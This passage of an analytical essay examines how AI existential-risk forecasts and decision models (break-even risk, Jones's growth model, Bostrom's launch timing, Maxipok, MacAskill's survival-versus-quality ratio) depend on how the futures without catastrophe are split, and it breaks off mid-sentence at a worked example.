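In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments relying on such forecasts. They argue that a forecaster has only a few ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers can count past car accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids by combining records of thousands of small impacts with physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.

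That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction by AI before 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives for persuading the other side, changed neither side's views much.

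Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that make forecasts about it, and a high p(doom) can show commitment to the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a government might restrict people's freedom based on a guess, but they don't object to academics or companies using such forecasts. They largely agree with Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that one-off events can have probabilities.

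The argument about missing past cases applies most strongly to catastrophe. Other parts of Dana's distribution do have past cases to count. Many democracies have become dictatorships, and some have recovered. Historians can also count how often health and incomes have risen for fifty years in a row. These records may be a poor guide if AI transforms society, but forecasters have even less to go on for extinction.

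The main reply is that people who refuse to state probabilities still rely on them when making decisions. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) made this point in *False Dichotomy Alert*, as part of an earlier dispute about forecasting rare disasters. Preparing for every conceivable threat would be far too expensive, so governments have to set priorities, and those priorities rest partly on unstated judgments of probability. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus applies the argument to Narayanan and Kapoor. They wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which raises the question of how much. They also wanted policies that suit a range of risk estimates, but didn't give the range. A commenter on their essay added that if policies should help even when the risk is negligible, they should also help when it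 is high.

People who make decisions also assume some split of the remainder. An official who approves a project because it has "only" a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe must believe something about the other 90%. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They use the story to show that people interpret the same number very differently, since they would reserve the label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. But Khan may have had high hopes for the other 85%, and a full distribution would have shown whether she did.

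AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* adds a comparison with early March 2020, when some people thought a global Covid pandemic was too speculative to worry about because predicting one required unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily outside China. The essay argues that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if it doesn't exist.

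Narayanan and Kapoor have since explained how they would make decisions instead. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend policies such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protection, which would help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI is right. Their essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that restrictions imposed before any harm has occurred need an especially strong justification. They would rather improve the defences of hospitals, power grids and other likely targets.

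This works well when a policy is useful in every row of Dana's table, since the split then makes no difference. But the 2025 essay also advises governments to cautiously encourage competition and open AI models. It admits that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and says governments should be ready to change course. The advice makes sense only if dangerous superintelligence is fairly unlikely or if there would be time to reverse the policy, and both are judgments of probability.

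So the reply is a good answer to anyone who hopes to avoid such judgments, but it doesn't make Dana's numbers any more accurate, and writing them down can make them look more authoritative than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish their evidence and methods with their figures, which seems a reasonable condition for publishing a distribution like hers.

### Why nobody can score the long-run forecast

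A weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on each of a hundred days should see rain on about twenty of them. Dana's forecast for 2100 can't be checked this way, because it covers a single outcome. If humanity is extinct by then, nobody will be able to check it. A flourishing world wouldn't prove her wrong, because she gave that outcome a 20% chance.

Even a clear result would be weak evidence of whose judgment was better. Suppose Ada and Boris, the forecasters from the first section, and Dana also predicted the state of the world in 2100, which turns out to be mediocre. Ada gave this a 9% chance, Dana 35% and Boris 45%. Someone who had trusted all three equally should then favour Dana over Ada by about 4 to 1 (35/9), but Boris over Dana by only about 1.3 to 1 (45/35).

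Very small probabilities are even harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which was better using the logarithmic score, a common scoring method, and about a trillion using the Brier score, another common method. This is a serious problem for people who argue over whether extinction has a 1% or a 0.001% chance. It matters less for Dana's figures, none of which is below 5%, but she still has no large set of similar questions to practise on.

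### Nearer indicators

Forecasters therefore ask questions that can be answered much sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for predicting AGI, recommends tracking intermediate milestones because so few forecasts in the field have been settled. Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer questions about AI's abilities and economic effects, if the outcome is clearly defined.

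Some of these questions get answers quickly. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

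This indicator measures the speed of AI progress, so it can help Dana choose between the AGI and no-AGI columns of her table, but not among the rows of the AGI column. Speed is also the main disagreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly by Narayanan, Kapoor and forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. We should learn fairly soon which side is closer to the truth.

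Authoritarian rule is a better indicator for troubled worlds. The Economist Intelligence Unit currently classes only two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 risk survey, the median expert expected that number to stay about the same through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, however, the experts saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by then.

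If this happens, Dana updates her distribution by estimating how likely the change would have been in each kind of world. She multiplies each estimate by that world's starting probability, then divides each product by the sum of the products. The figures in the third column below are again invented.

| Outcome in 2100 | Before | Chance of two more authoritarian states by 2040 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
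| Existential catastrophe | 25% | 30% | 34% |
| Flourishing world | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Mediocre world | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| Troubled world | 15% | 50% | 34% |
| Unclassified | 5% | 20% | 4% |

The total is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 22%. For troubled worlds, the new figure is 0.075/0.2225, or 34%. The total is Dana's implied forecast for 2040, which she can compare with other people's. The experts assumed rapid AI progress when they gave their 25%. Unless Dana is nearly certain of rapid progress, she is probably more pessimistic than they are, and she may want to lower some of the numbers in the third column.

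The same arithmetic can expose contradictions. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* describes someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, this person would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk afterwards is one in 100,000, ten times the person's original total. To be consistent with that total, the estimate after the attack could be one in 10,000 at most.

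An indicator also needs a precise definition, which can exclude events that the question seems meant to cover. The experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, days after the survey closed, the US government ordered that all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models be suspended. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

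Accuracy on near-term questions hasn't yet helped identify whose long-term forecasts to trust. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's review, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, and participants' accuracy on those had almost no correlation with how worried they were about existential risk. The next group of questions will be settled in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom says by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

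## Decisions about whether and when to build superintelligence

A model that allows only catastrophe or a very good future can make building superintelligence look like a much better gamble than it is.

### The break-even risk

Let catastrophe be worth 0, today's world 1, and success U. If building superintelligence has a probability p of causing catastrophe and otherwise brings success, its expected value is p × 0 + (1 − p) × U. This is better than staying with today's world if (1 − p) × U is more than 1, or

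p < 1 − 1/U

The gamble is worth taking if the risk is below 90% for U = 10, or below 67% for U = 3.

These limits sound reckless, partly because U is easy to misread. If you value success at 10 on this scale, you would accept up to a 90% chance of catastrophe to get it. An income ten times as high doesn't make a world worth 10. Someone who would refuse a coin toss between extinction and a wonderful future values that future at less than 2.

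Now suppose that avoiding catastrophe doesn't guarantee success. In the distribution from the previous section, Dana imagined 15 worlds without catastrophe, of which 4 were flourishing, 7 mediocre, 3 troubled and 1 unclassified. Let a flourishing world be worth U, a mediocre one 1.5, a troubled one 0.5 and an unclassified one 1. The average value of the 15 worlds is

V = (4U + 7 × 1.5 + 3 × 0.5 + 1)/15 = (4U + 13)/15

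The gamble is now worth taking if the risk is below 1 − 1/V. For U = 10, V is 3.53 and the limit falls from 90% to 72%. For U = 3, V is 1.67 and the limit falls from 67% to 40%. The table also shows the limits for Boris, from the first section, who expects only a tenth of the worlds without catastrophe to be flourishing.

| Value of a flourishing world (U) | Two outcomes | Dana's split | Boris's split |
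|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 29% | 13% |
| 3 | 67% | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 80% | 55% | 31% |
| 10 | 90% | 72% | 49% |
| 35 | 97% | 90% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% |

The gamble breaks even when the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1/V, so the correction is larger for modest benefits. When U is 1,000, Dana's split raises that break-even chance from 0.1% to 0.4%, which would change hardly anyone's decision. When U is 3, it raises the chance from 33% to 60%. When U is below about 3.5, the gap in percentage points shrinks again, but only because the limit was lower to begin with.

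Geoffrey Irving estimated the risk at about 50%. At that level, building superintelligence is the better choice in the two-outcome model if success is worth more than 2, but with Dana's split a flourishing world has to be worth more than 4.25. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would make the same decision in every cell of the table.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Survivors keep the wealth they have gained when they stop using it. The best time to stop is when a year of life has become worth 10 times a year's consumption, the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. In the United States, a year of life is now worth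 about 6 times a year's consumption (roughly $250,000 compared with about $40,000 per person).

How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is only 5, and they shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

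In the second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the technology. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. If AI doesn't kill everyone, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. In some versions, AI also halves the death rate, so people live for 200 years on average. The highest acceptable risk is 1 minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it, which is the break-even formula again.

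| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The 7.1% figure implies that infinite consumption has a U of only about 1.08 when γ is 2. Welfare has a ceiling in this case, and Americans are already fairly close to it. Longer lives justify much more risk because they offset the risk of death directly. Jones gives a simple example in which doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%, or 1 − 1/2.

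Giving future welfare more weight can raise or lower the limit on acceptable extinction risk. In Jones's calculations, it lowers the limit for infinite consumption with γ at 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%, since extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

Every survivor in the model shares in the growth, and AI never leaves survivors worse off than they would have been without it. Jones notes that poor people have more reason to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them, but they would gain only if the new wealth reached them. Suppose that γ is 2 and survivors get fast growth and longer lives in only 4 of Dana's 15 worlds, while in the other 11 life goes on as it would have without AI. The limit then falls from 29% to about 10%, even though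 no survivors are worse off.

Jones notes that the model also omits the possibility that safety research might lower the risk if people waited. It treats a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of a tenth of the population as equally bad, although many people feel that the chance of extinction is worse. Houlden's *An Extension for EAs* (2024) adds safety progress and the option of pausing. A coding error affected its original results on pauses, and the corrected code, released in August 2025, produced further cases in which a pause is best.

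### Bostrom's comparison of 40 years with 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people already alive. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence isn't safe for people alive today either.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. Launching at once then increases life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. Bostrom also lets life after a successful launch be better than life now. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life,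 the limit is

1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

He tries a much smaller benefit as well, in which people gain only 20 years.

| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

A life of 60 years at twice the quality counts as 120 years, three times the 40 it is compared with, so this is the U = 3 case from the break-even calculation.

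Bostrom calls the 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infectious diseases. But a conservative estimate of the benefit's size doesn't account for the chance that people won't get it. If life expectancy rises to 1,400 years in only 4 of Dana's 15 worlds and stays at 40 in the rest, the average is 403 years and the limit falls from 97% to 90%. If the benefit is only 20 extra years, restricting it to those 4 worlds lowers the limit from 33% to 12%.

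Bostrom could fairly reply that even a mediocre or troubled world might have the medicine. A person who lives for 1,400 years at half of today's quality still gets 17.5 times the quality-adjusted life of someone who lives for 40. The split then hardly matters if these lives are worth living. But he gives every life a positive quality weight, so his model can't represent a future in which people live for centuries in misery and would be better off dead.

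Bostrom uses P(doom) to mean the probability that AI causes human extinction. He adds that people could accept an even higher chance of misaligned superintelligence, perhaps 100%, because it might not kill everyone. People living under an AI takeover therefore count as survivors, and the basic model gives them the same long lives as everyone else. Someone who enters a doom probability that includes permanent disempowerment into the model is using a different definition from Bostrom's.

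The model also treats 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40, though few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Later versions give extra years less weight, using a γ of 0.26 from health economics. In the simplest model, this γ would lower U from 35 to about 14 and the limit from 97% to 93%. It applies to years of healthy life, so it isn't comparable with Jones's γ, which applies to consumption.

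*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew the most criticism for leaving out future generations. A commenter on the online version complained that the paper should have stated its central assumptions up front. The reply was that the subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", does so, and that governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That is a reasonable defence of studying the question, but it doesn't make the 97% a good guide for anyone who cares about those people, since extinction would also prevent them from ever existing.

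Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician, finds it abhorrent to argue for faster AI development in present circumstances, and he reads Bostrom's paper as mostly doing that. One of his worries is that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom says older people should generally prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence than younger people, other things being equal, but he acknowledges that many people will disagree about how large the risk is. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, sums up the paper as saying we should "go for it". Bostrom is more careful, and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

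### How long to wait

Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch. Waiting gives safety researchers time to lower the risk, but people die in the meantime. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the best delay in his basic timing model is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. For example, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. Starting from 50%, it is 9.4 years. Very slow safety progress usually favours an early launch, because there is little to gain by waiting. Very fast progress also keeps the wait short, because the work is soon done.

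Replacing the 1,400 years with the average over all 15 worlds adds Dana's split to this model too. The table shows the best delay when the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year.

| Life expectancy after success | Every surviving world benefits | Only flourishing worlds benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 8 months | 17 months |
| 60 years | 10.8 years | 20.7 years |

The delay roughly doubles in both rows, adding nine months in the first and ten years in the second. These figures assume that Dana's split would stay the same however long people waited. If countries could use the time to agree on how to share the benefits, or to make a coup harder, a longer delay might be worthwhile even if it didn't lower the risk of extinction.

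A more detailed model starts before anyone can build AGI. Bostrom expects safety research to progress much faster once researchers can study the actual system, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI is possible, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50%.

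In another version, nobody knows the initial risk, but safety tests give some evidence about it. Developers can then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In a scenario with faster early safety progress, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

Bostrom warns that pauses could go badly in practice. Research might move to military programmes or less careful countries, or computing power might build up during the pause and make later progress more sudden. Enforcing a worldwide ban might also require a control system that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. Several of these dangers could produce a troubled world without causing extinction, which is a reason to consider the whole distribution of outcomes for a pause as well as for a launch.

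### The future without superintelligence

Comparing success with today's world leaves out what would happen if nobody built superintelligence. Jones partly accounts for this by letting consumption grow without AI, and Bostrom by counting the deaths that would occur without superintelligence. The break-even table above does not, since it gives not building superintelligence a fixed value of 1.

Dana has already estimated how the world might look in 2100 with and without AGI. If we let AGI stand in for superintelligence and give her outcomes the same values as before, the two expected values are:

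- With AGI: 0.24U + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.24U + 0.51
- Without AGI: 0.04U + 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.04U + 1.21

AGI is clearly better when U = 10 (2.91 against 1.61) and slightly worse when U = 3 (1.23 against 1.33). The two options are equal when U = 3.5.

Dana gives AGI a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. When U is 3, the two-outcome model allows a risk of up to 67%, so the gamble looks easy to justify. Using her split of the futures that contain AGI lowers the limit to 43%. If she also changes the baseline from today's world to the future she expects without AGI, the limit falls to 24% and the gamble is no longer worth taking. Both corrections are needed to reverse the decision, because the limit stays above 30% with the split alone and would be 56% with the new baseline alone.

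This result depends on her invented numbers, especially the 1.5 for a mediocre world. Her second column also describes worlds where AGI happens not to arrive. A ban strict enough to prevent AGI might make a troubled world more likely, which would lower the value of not building it.

### What AI company leaders say about the rest

Several leaders of AI companies have publicly described the future as if it had only two outcomes. The clearest example is Dario Amodei's estimate, reported by Axios in September 2025, of a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". If the other 25% is worth nothing, the gamble has a higher expected value than today's world as long as success is worth more than 1.33 times as much as today's world.

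In September 2024, Elon Musk put the chance of prosperity at 80% and the chance of human annihilation at 20%, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk explains his 80/20 prediction for what AI means for humans* (2024). He explicitly ruled out a middle outcome on Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025, saying AI would be "either super awesome or super bad" and "It's not going to be something in the middle." Both quotations are in *Joe Rogan #2281 (2025)* on Musk Wiki, a fan site that links them to a transcript. Musk describes the good outcome with equal confidence, predicting that everyone will have better medical care than the US president gets now (Fortune, 2026).

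Both men have also described futures that don't fit this picture. In the same podcast, Musk worried about an all-powerful and oppressive "nanny AI", which he called a "miserable outcome". People would presumably be alive in that world, so it falls outside his 20% for annihilation, but it isn't awesome either. Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) reported that at the event where Amodei gave his 75%, he also discussed a possible "bloodbath" in white-collar jobs, though he said it wasn't certain. A world in which AI cures many diseases while millions of office workers lose their careers could be mediocre, or even troubled, depending on how governments respond.

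Amodei's later writing allows more for the possibility of such a world. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his January 2026 essay, which describes a "turbulent and inevitable" passage that will test humanity. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called himself optimistic in 2025 but said that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". He gave no odds for how good the future would be if catastrophe were avoided. Like Amodei's 75%, most of these statements were spoken answers to interviewers rather than carefully considered forecasts.

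### When two outcomes are enough

The best defence of a simple model is that it isolates one trade-off. Jones says his aim is to show how the answer changes with the assumptions, not to decide whether to shut AI down. His finding that longer lives justify far more risk than greater wealth does would be harder to see in a model with twenty kinds of future. Adding mediocre worlds lowers his limits on acceptable risk but doesn't overturn that finding. Bostrom likewise advises readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* not to fixate on the specific numbers.

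A large enough benefit can also make the middle outcomes matter little. If a flourishing world is worth 1,000, its value dominates the average even for Boris, who thinks only a tenth of the worlds without catastrophe flourish. This defence works only if U is still large after being multiplied by the chance of a flourishing world, and if the actual risk is well below the corrected limit. Boris's chance reduces a benefit of 35 to 3.5, which is too small to make the other worlds irrelevant. Someone who accepts Dichotomy can leave out the middle altogether, provided that the futures without catastrophe are very good.

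People who think welfare has a low ceiling, as in Jones's model when γ is 2, can't use this defence, because on their view no future is worth 1,000 times as much as the present.

The defence also fails if the bad futures get worse as the good ones get better. For example, medicine that could keep people healthy for 1,400 years could also be used to keep a prisoner alive that long. Suppose that each of Dana's three troubled worlds is twice as bad as a flourishing world is good, with a value of −2U instead of 0.5. The average value of her 15 worlds is then (11.5 − 2U)/15, which is below 1 for every positive U, so the gamble would be worse than today's world even with no risk of catastrophe.

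## Choosing between preventing catastrophe, improving the future and reducing other risks

People who want to protect the long-term future have to decide how to spend their time and money, and the choice depends on how good they think the future would be if humanity survived. If every future without a catastrophe is close to perfect, the only useful thing they can do is help prevent catastrophe. Nick Bostrom proposed a rule that fits this view, called Maxipok. Under this rule, anyone trying to do good impartially should "maximize the probability of an OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

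### When Maxipok gives the right answer

Suppose a donor can pay for either vaccines against engineered diseases or a campaign to make future treaties on the rights of digital minds expire unless countries renew them. The vaccines would make humanity slightly more likely to survive, and the campaign would slightly improve the survivors' chances of correcting a mistake. If the futures without catastrophe are near-utopias, the survivors would do very well anyway, so the donor should pay for the vaccines. If many of those futures are mediocre or troubled, the campaign might do more good. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests such renewal clauses, along with a temporary ban on claiming territory in space.

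Maxipok could also be right if every surviving civilization were bound to end up equally mediocre. Preventing catastrophe would then still be the only way to help, though it would achieve much less. The rule only requires some reason to think that people can't do much to change how good the future is if humanity survives. Dichotomy would be one such reason.

Beckstead (2013) raised this objection in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. He accepted Bostrom's case that humanity's long-term potential matters enormously, but pointed out that many kinds of action might affect that potential, and that Bostrom's argument gave no special reason to favour reducing existential risk over the others.

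One reply is that only catastrophes have lasting effects. Empires fall and laws change, so perhaps nothing else we do now will make a difference in a million years. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this would instead support maximizing the chance that a civilization descended from ours survives in some form, which is a narrower rule than Maxipok. An AI system that killed everyone might build such a civilization, so the narrower rule would give people no reason to work on AI alignment. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that the effects of everything else fade. Digital agents can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and check that their goals haven't changed, so they could enforce a constitution indefinitely. A dictator who was secure for only ten years might use that time to stay in power for another twenty, and then use AGI to make the regime permanent.

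A better defence is that Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, so it can be useful even if it sometimes fails. It is also easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that could end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on what a good future looks like. Supporters can add that the worst kinds of lock-in are themselves existential catastrophes, so following the rule already means trying to prevent them. That is true only if they define catastrophe more broadly than extinction.

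### Separating survival from the quality of the future

*Beyond Existential Risk* splits the effect of an action into two parts. Call the action x, and compare it with a baseline b, in which the person simply wastes the time or money:

ΔEVₓ = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

- ΔEVₓ is the difference that the action makes to the expected value of the future.
- Pₓ is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the person takes the action, and P_b is the same probability under the baseline.
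- Kₓ is the expected value of the future if the person takes the action and no catastrophe happens, and K_b is the same value under the baseline.

The first half of the formula is the benefit of making survival more likely, and the second half is the benefit of making the future better if humanity survives. In the formula, catastrophe has a value of zero. Following Maxipok means considering only the first half, which does no harm if every available action leaves K almost unchanged.

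The essay gives an example in which this goes wrong. In an imagined future, small terrorist groups can make biological weapons that would kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would cut the risk to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future is worth 1 without the government, the effect of creating it is

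(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

The expected value of the future falls from 0.99 to 0.95, a loss of about 4%. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice because it makes survival more likely, and it would be even if the risk were one in a million.

The example depends on the loss being permanent. If the government fell after 200 years and humanity lasted for millions more, the damage would be negligible and Maxipok would be right. The example also depends on the 1% risk lasting for only one century. If terrorists would otherwise pose the same risk in every century, the total would reach almost 6% after six centuries (1 − 0.99⁶). Preventing all of that risk would then outweigh the 5% loss caused by the government, provided that most of the future's value came after those six centuries.

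The formula also works for less dramatic choices. If a flourishing world is worth 10 times as much as today's, then with the values from the previous section, the average world without catastrophe in Dana's distribution is worth 3.53. A policy that turned one of her seven mediocre worlds into a flourishing one would add 0.75 × (10 − 1.5)/15, or 0.425. To gain that much only by preventing catastrophe, she would have to cut the risk from 25% to 13%. Nobody knows which of these would be harder to do, but under Maxipok she would ignore the policy that improves the mediocre world.

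### Comparing the two shortfalls

MacAskill uses a similar formula to compare the size of the two problems, in which the overall value of the future is roughly S × F. S is the probability of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value, and F is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the best feasible future.

He illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best, figures close to his own views. The overall value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. By this measure the shortfall in quality is 36 times as large as the shortfall in survival. In general, the ratio is

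S × (1 − F) / (F × (1 − S))

| Chance of survival (S) | Value given survival (F) | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfect quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 points | 8 points | 0.44 |
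| 95% | 90% | 4.5 points | 9.5 points | 2.1 |

The first four ratios are MacAskill's, and the last two use a value close to the one assumed in the near-utopia reading. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and can expect 90% of the possible value if it does, the shortfall in survival is more than twice as large as the shortfall in quality. People who expect a near-utopia are therefore right to concentrate on survival at that level of risk. At 95% survival, the ratio is above 1 again because little risk is left to remove.

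The ratio is above 1 whenever S is larger than F. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% and the value given survival at 10% would still get a ratio of 9. The two problems would be equally large only if the chance of survival also fell to 10%.

MacAskill's case depends much more on his 10% estimate for F than on his 80% estimate for S. The 10% comes partly from the contested moral views about enormous populations discussed earlier. Someone who thinks that common-sense utopia is almost as good as a future can be, and that humanity will probably reach it, might put F at 80%, which makes the ratio exactly 1 if S is also 80%.

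Readers can't put their own doom probability into the formula without checking how it defines survival. In a supplement that MacAskill wrote with the economist Philip Trammell, a future counts as a failure to survive only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. An AI takeover that left 2% of the possible value would count as survival with very low quality, and so would some human coups. Futures full of suffering also lower F instead of S. MacAskill and Trammell admit that this can be unintuitive, but say they couldn't find a better dividing line.

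### Whether anyone can improve the quality

A large problem isn't worth working on if nobody can do anything about it. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view, and it is why he claims only that improving the quality of the future is about as important as improving the chance of survival.

With his figures, the objection becomes a break-even test. Suppose $1 billion could remove one hundredth of the risk of catastrophe, cutting it from 20% to 19.8%. The gain would be 0.002 × 0.1, or 0.02% of the value of the best feasible future. Spending the same money on improving the future would match that gain if it raised the value given survival from 10% to 10.025%. That increase is too small for anyone to measure, and a well-meant treaty might easily lower the value by the same amount.

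The supplement gives several reasons to expect work on quality to be harder. A company or a single country can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers or pay for alignment research without anyone else's permission. Rules about digital minds or distant galaxies generally need new laws and often international agreements. Some people will also oppose those rules out of self-interest. For example, a company that makes money from digital workers might not want them to have rights.

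Timing is another difficulty. Many of these questions will become urgent only once AI is much more capable, when AI systems may be able to do most of the research themselves, and early work may turn out to be irrelevant. Establishing AI safety as a field took years, and superintelligence might arrive before similar work on the quality of the future has any effect. MacAskill and Trammell say such work looks better if AGI is at least three years away.

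But AI safety once looked hopeless too. MacAskill and Trammell say they were very sceptical at first, when there were almost no organizations to fund or join. Researchers made progress partly by studying easier versions of the problem in existing AI systems, and people who care about the quality of the future could do the same. For example, governments will soon have to decide who owns the minerals in asteroids, which might set a precedent for star systems, and AI companies already have to choose which values to give their models.

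The supplement roughly estimates that the problem of quality is about 100 times as large as the problem of survival and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. Since the differences in neglectedness and difficulty roughly cancel out, these estimates, taken literally, would make work on quality about 100 times as valuable as work on survival. MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that it is at least comparable in value. Their caution seems right, because a small change in the other guesses could easily cancel out a factor of 100 in one of them.

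The claim that improving the future is more neglected than preventing catastrophe is easier to defend. US government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that price, removing a 0.1 percentage point chance that everyone in the country dies is worth over $1 trillion. Governments spend far less than that, but people clearly want to survive, and a frightening accident could lead governments to spend more. Few voters feel as strongly about how people will use other galaxies. Even the people working on existential risk who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security wanted, on average, more resources for improving the futures in which humanity survives.

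### Which worlds get saved

In *Which World Gets Saved*, Trammell (2018) argues that a world saved from catastrophe may not be as good as other surviving worlds. The comparison so far has assumed that they are equally good. In his example, violence might keep declining until people live in peace forever, or anger and impulsiveness might always lead to new wars and mass torture. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world, but a nuclear war is much more likely in the violent one, so people who prevent nuclear wars will mostly save violent worlds.

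If violent worlds have good futures on the whole, preventing nuclear war is still worthwhile, but deflecting an asteroid may do more good for the same reduction in risk. If their futures are worse than extinction, preventing nuclear war does harm. Trammell compares such a war to a fuse that switches off the lights before the house burns down.

The supplement works through a case with numbers. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run:

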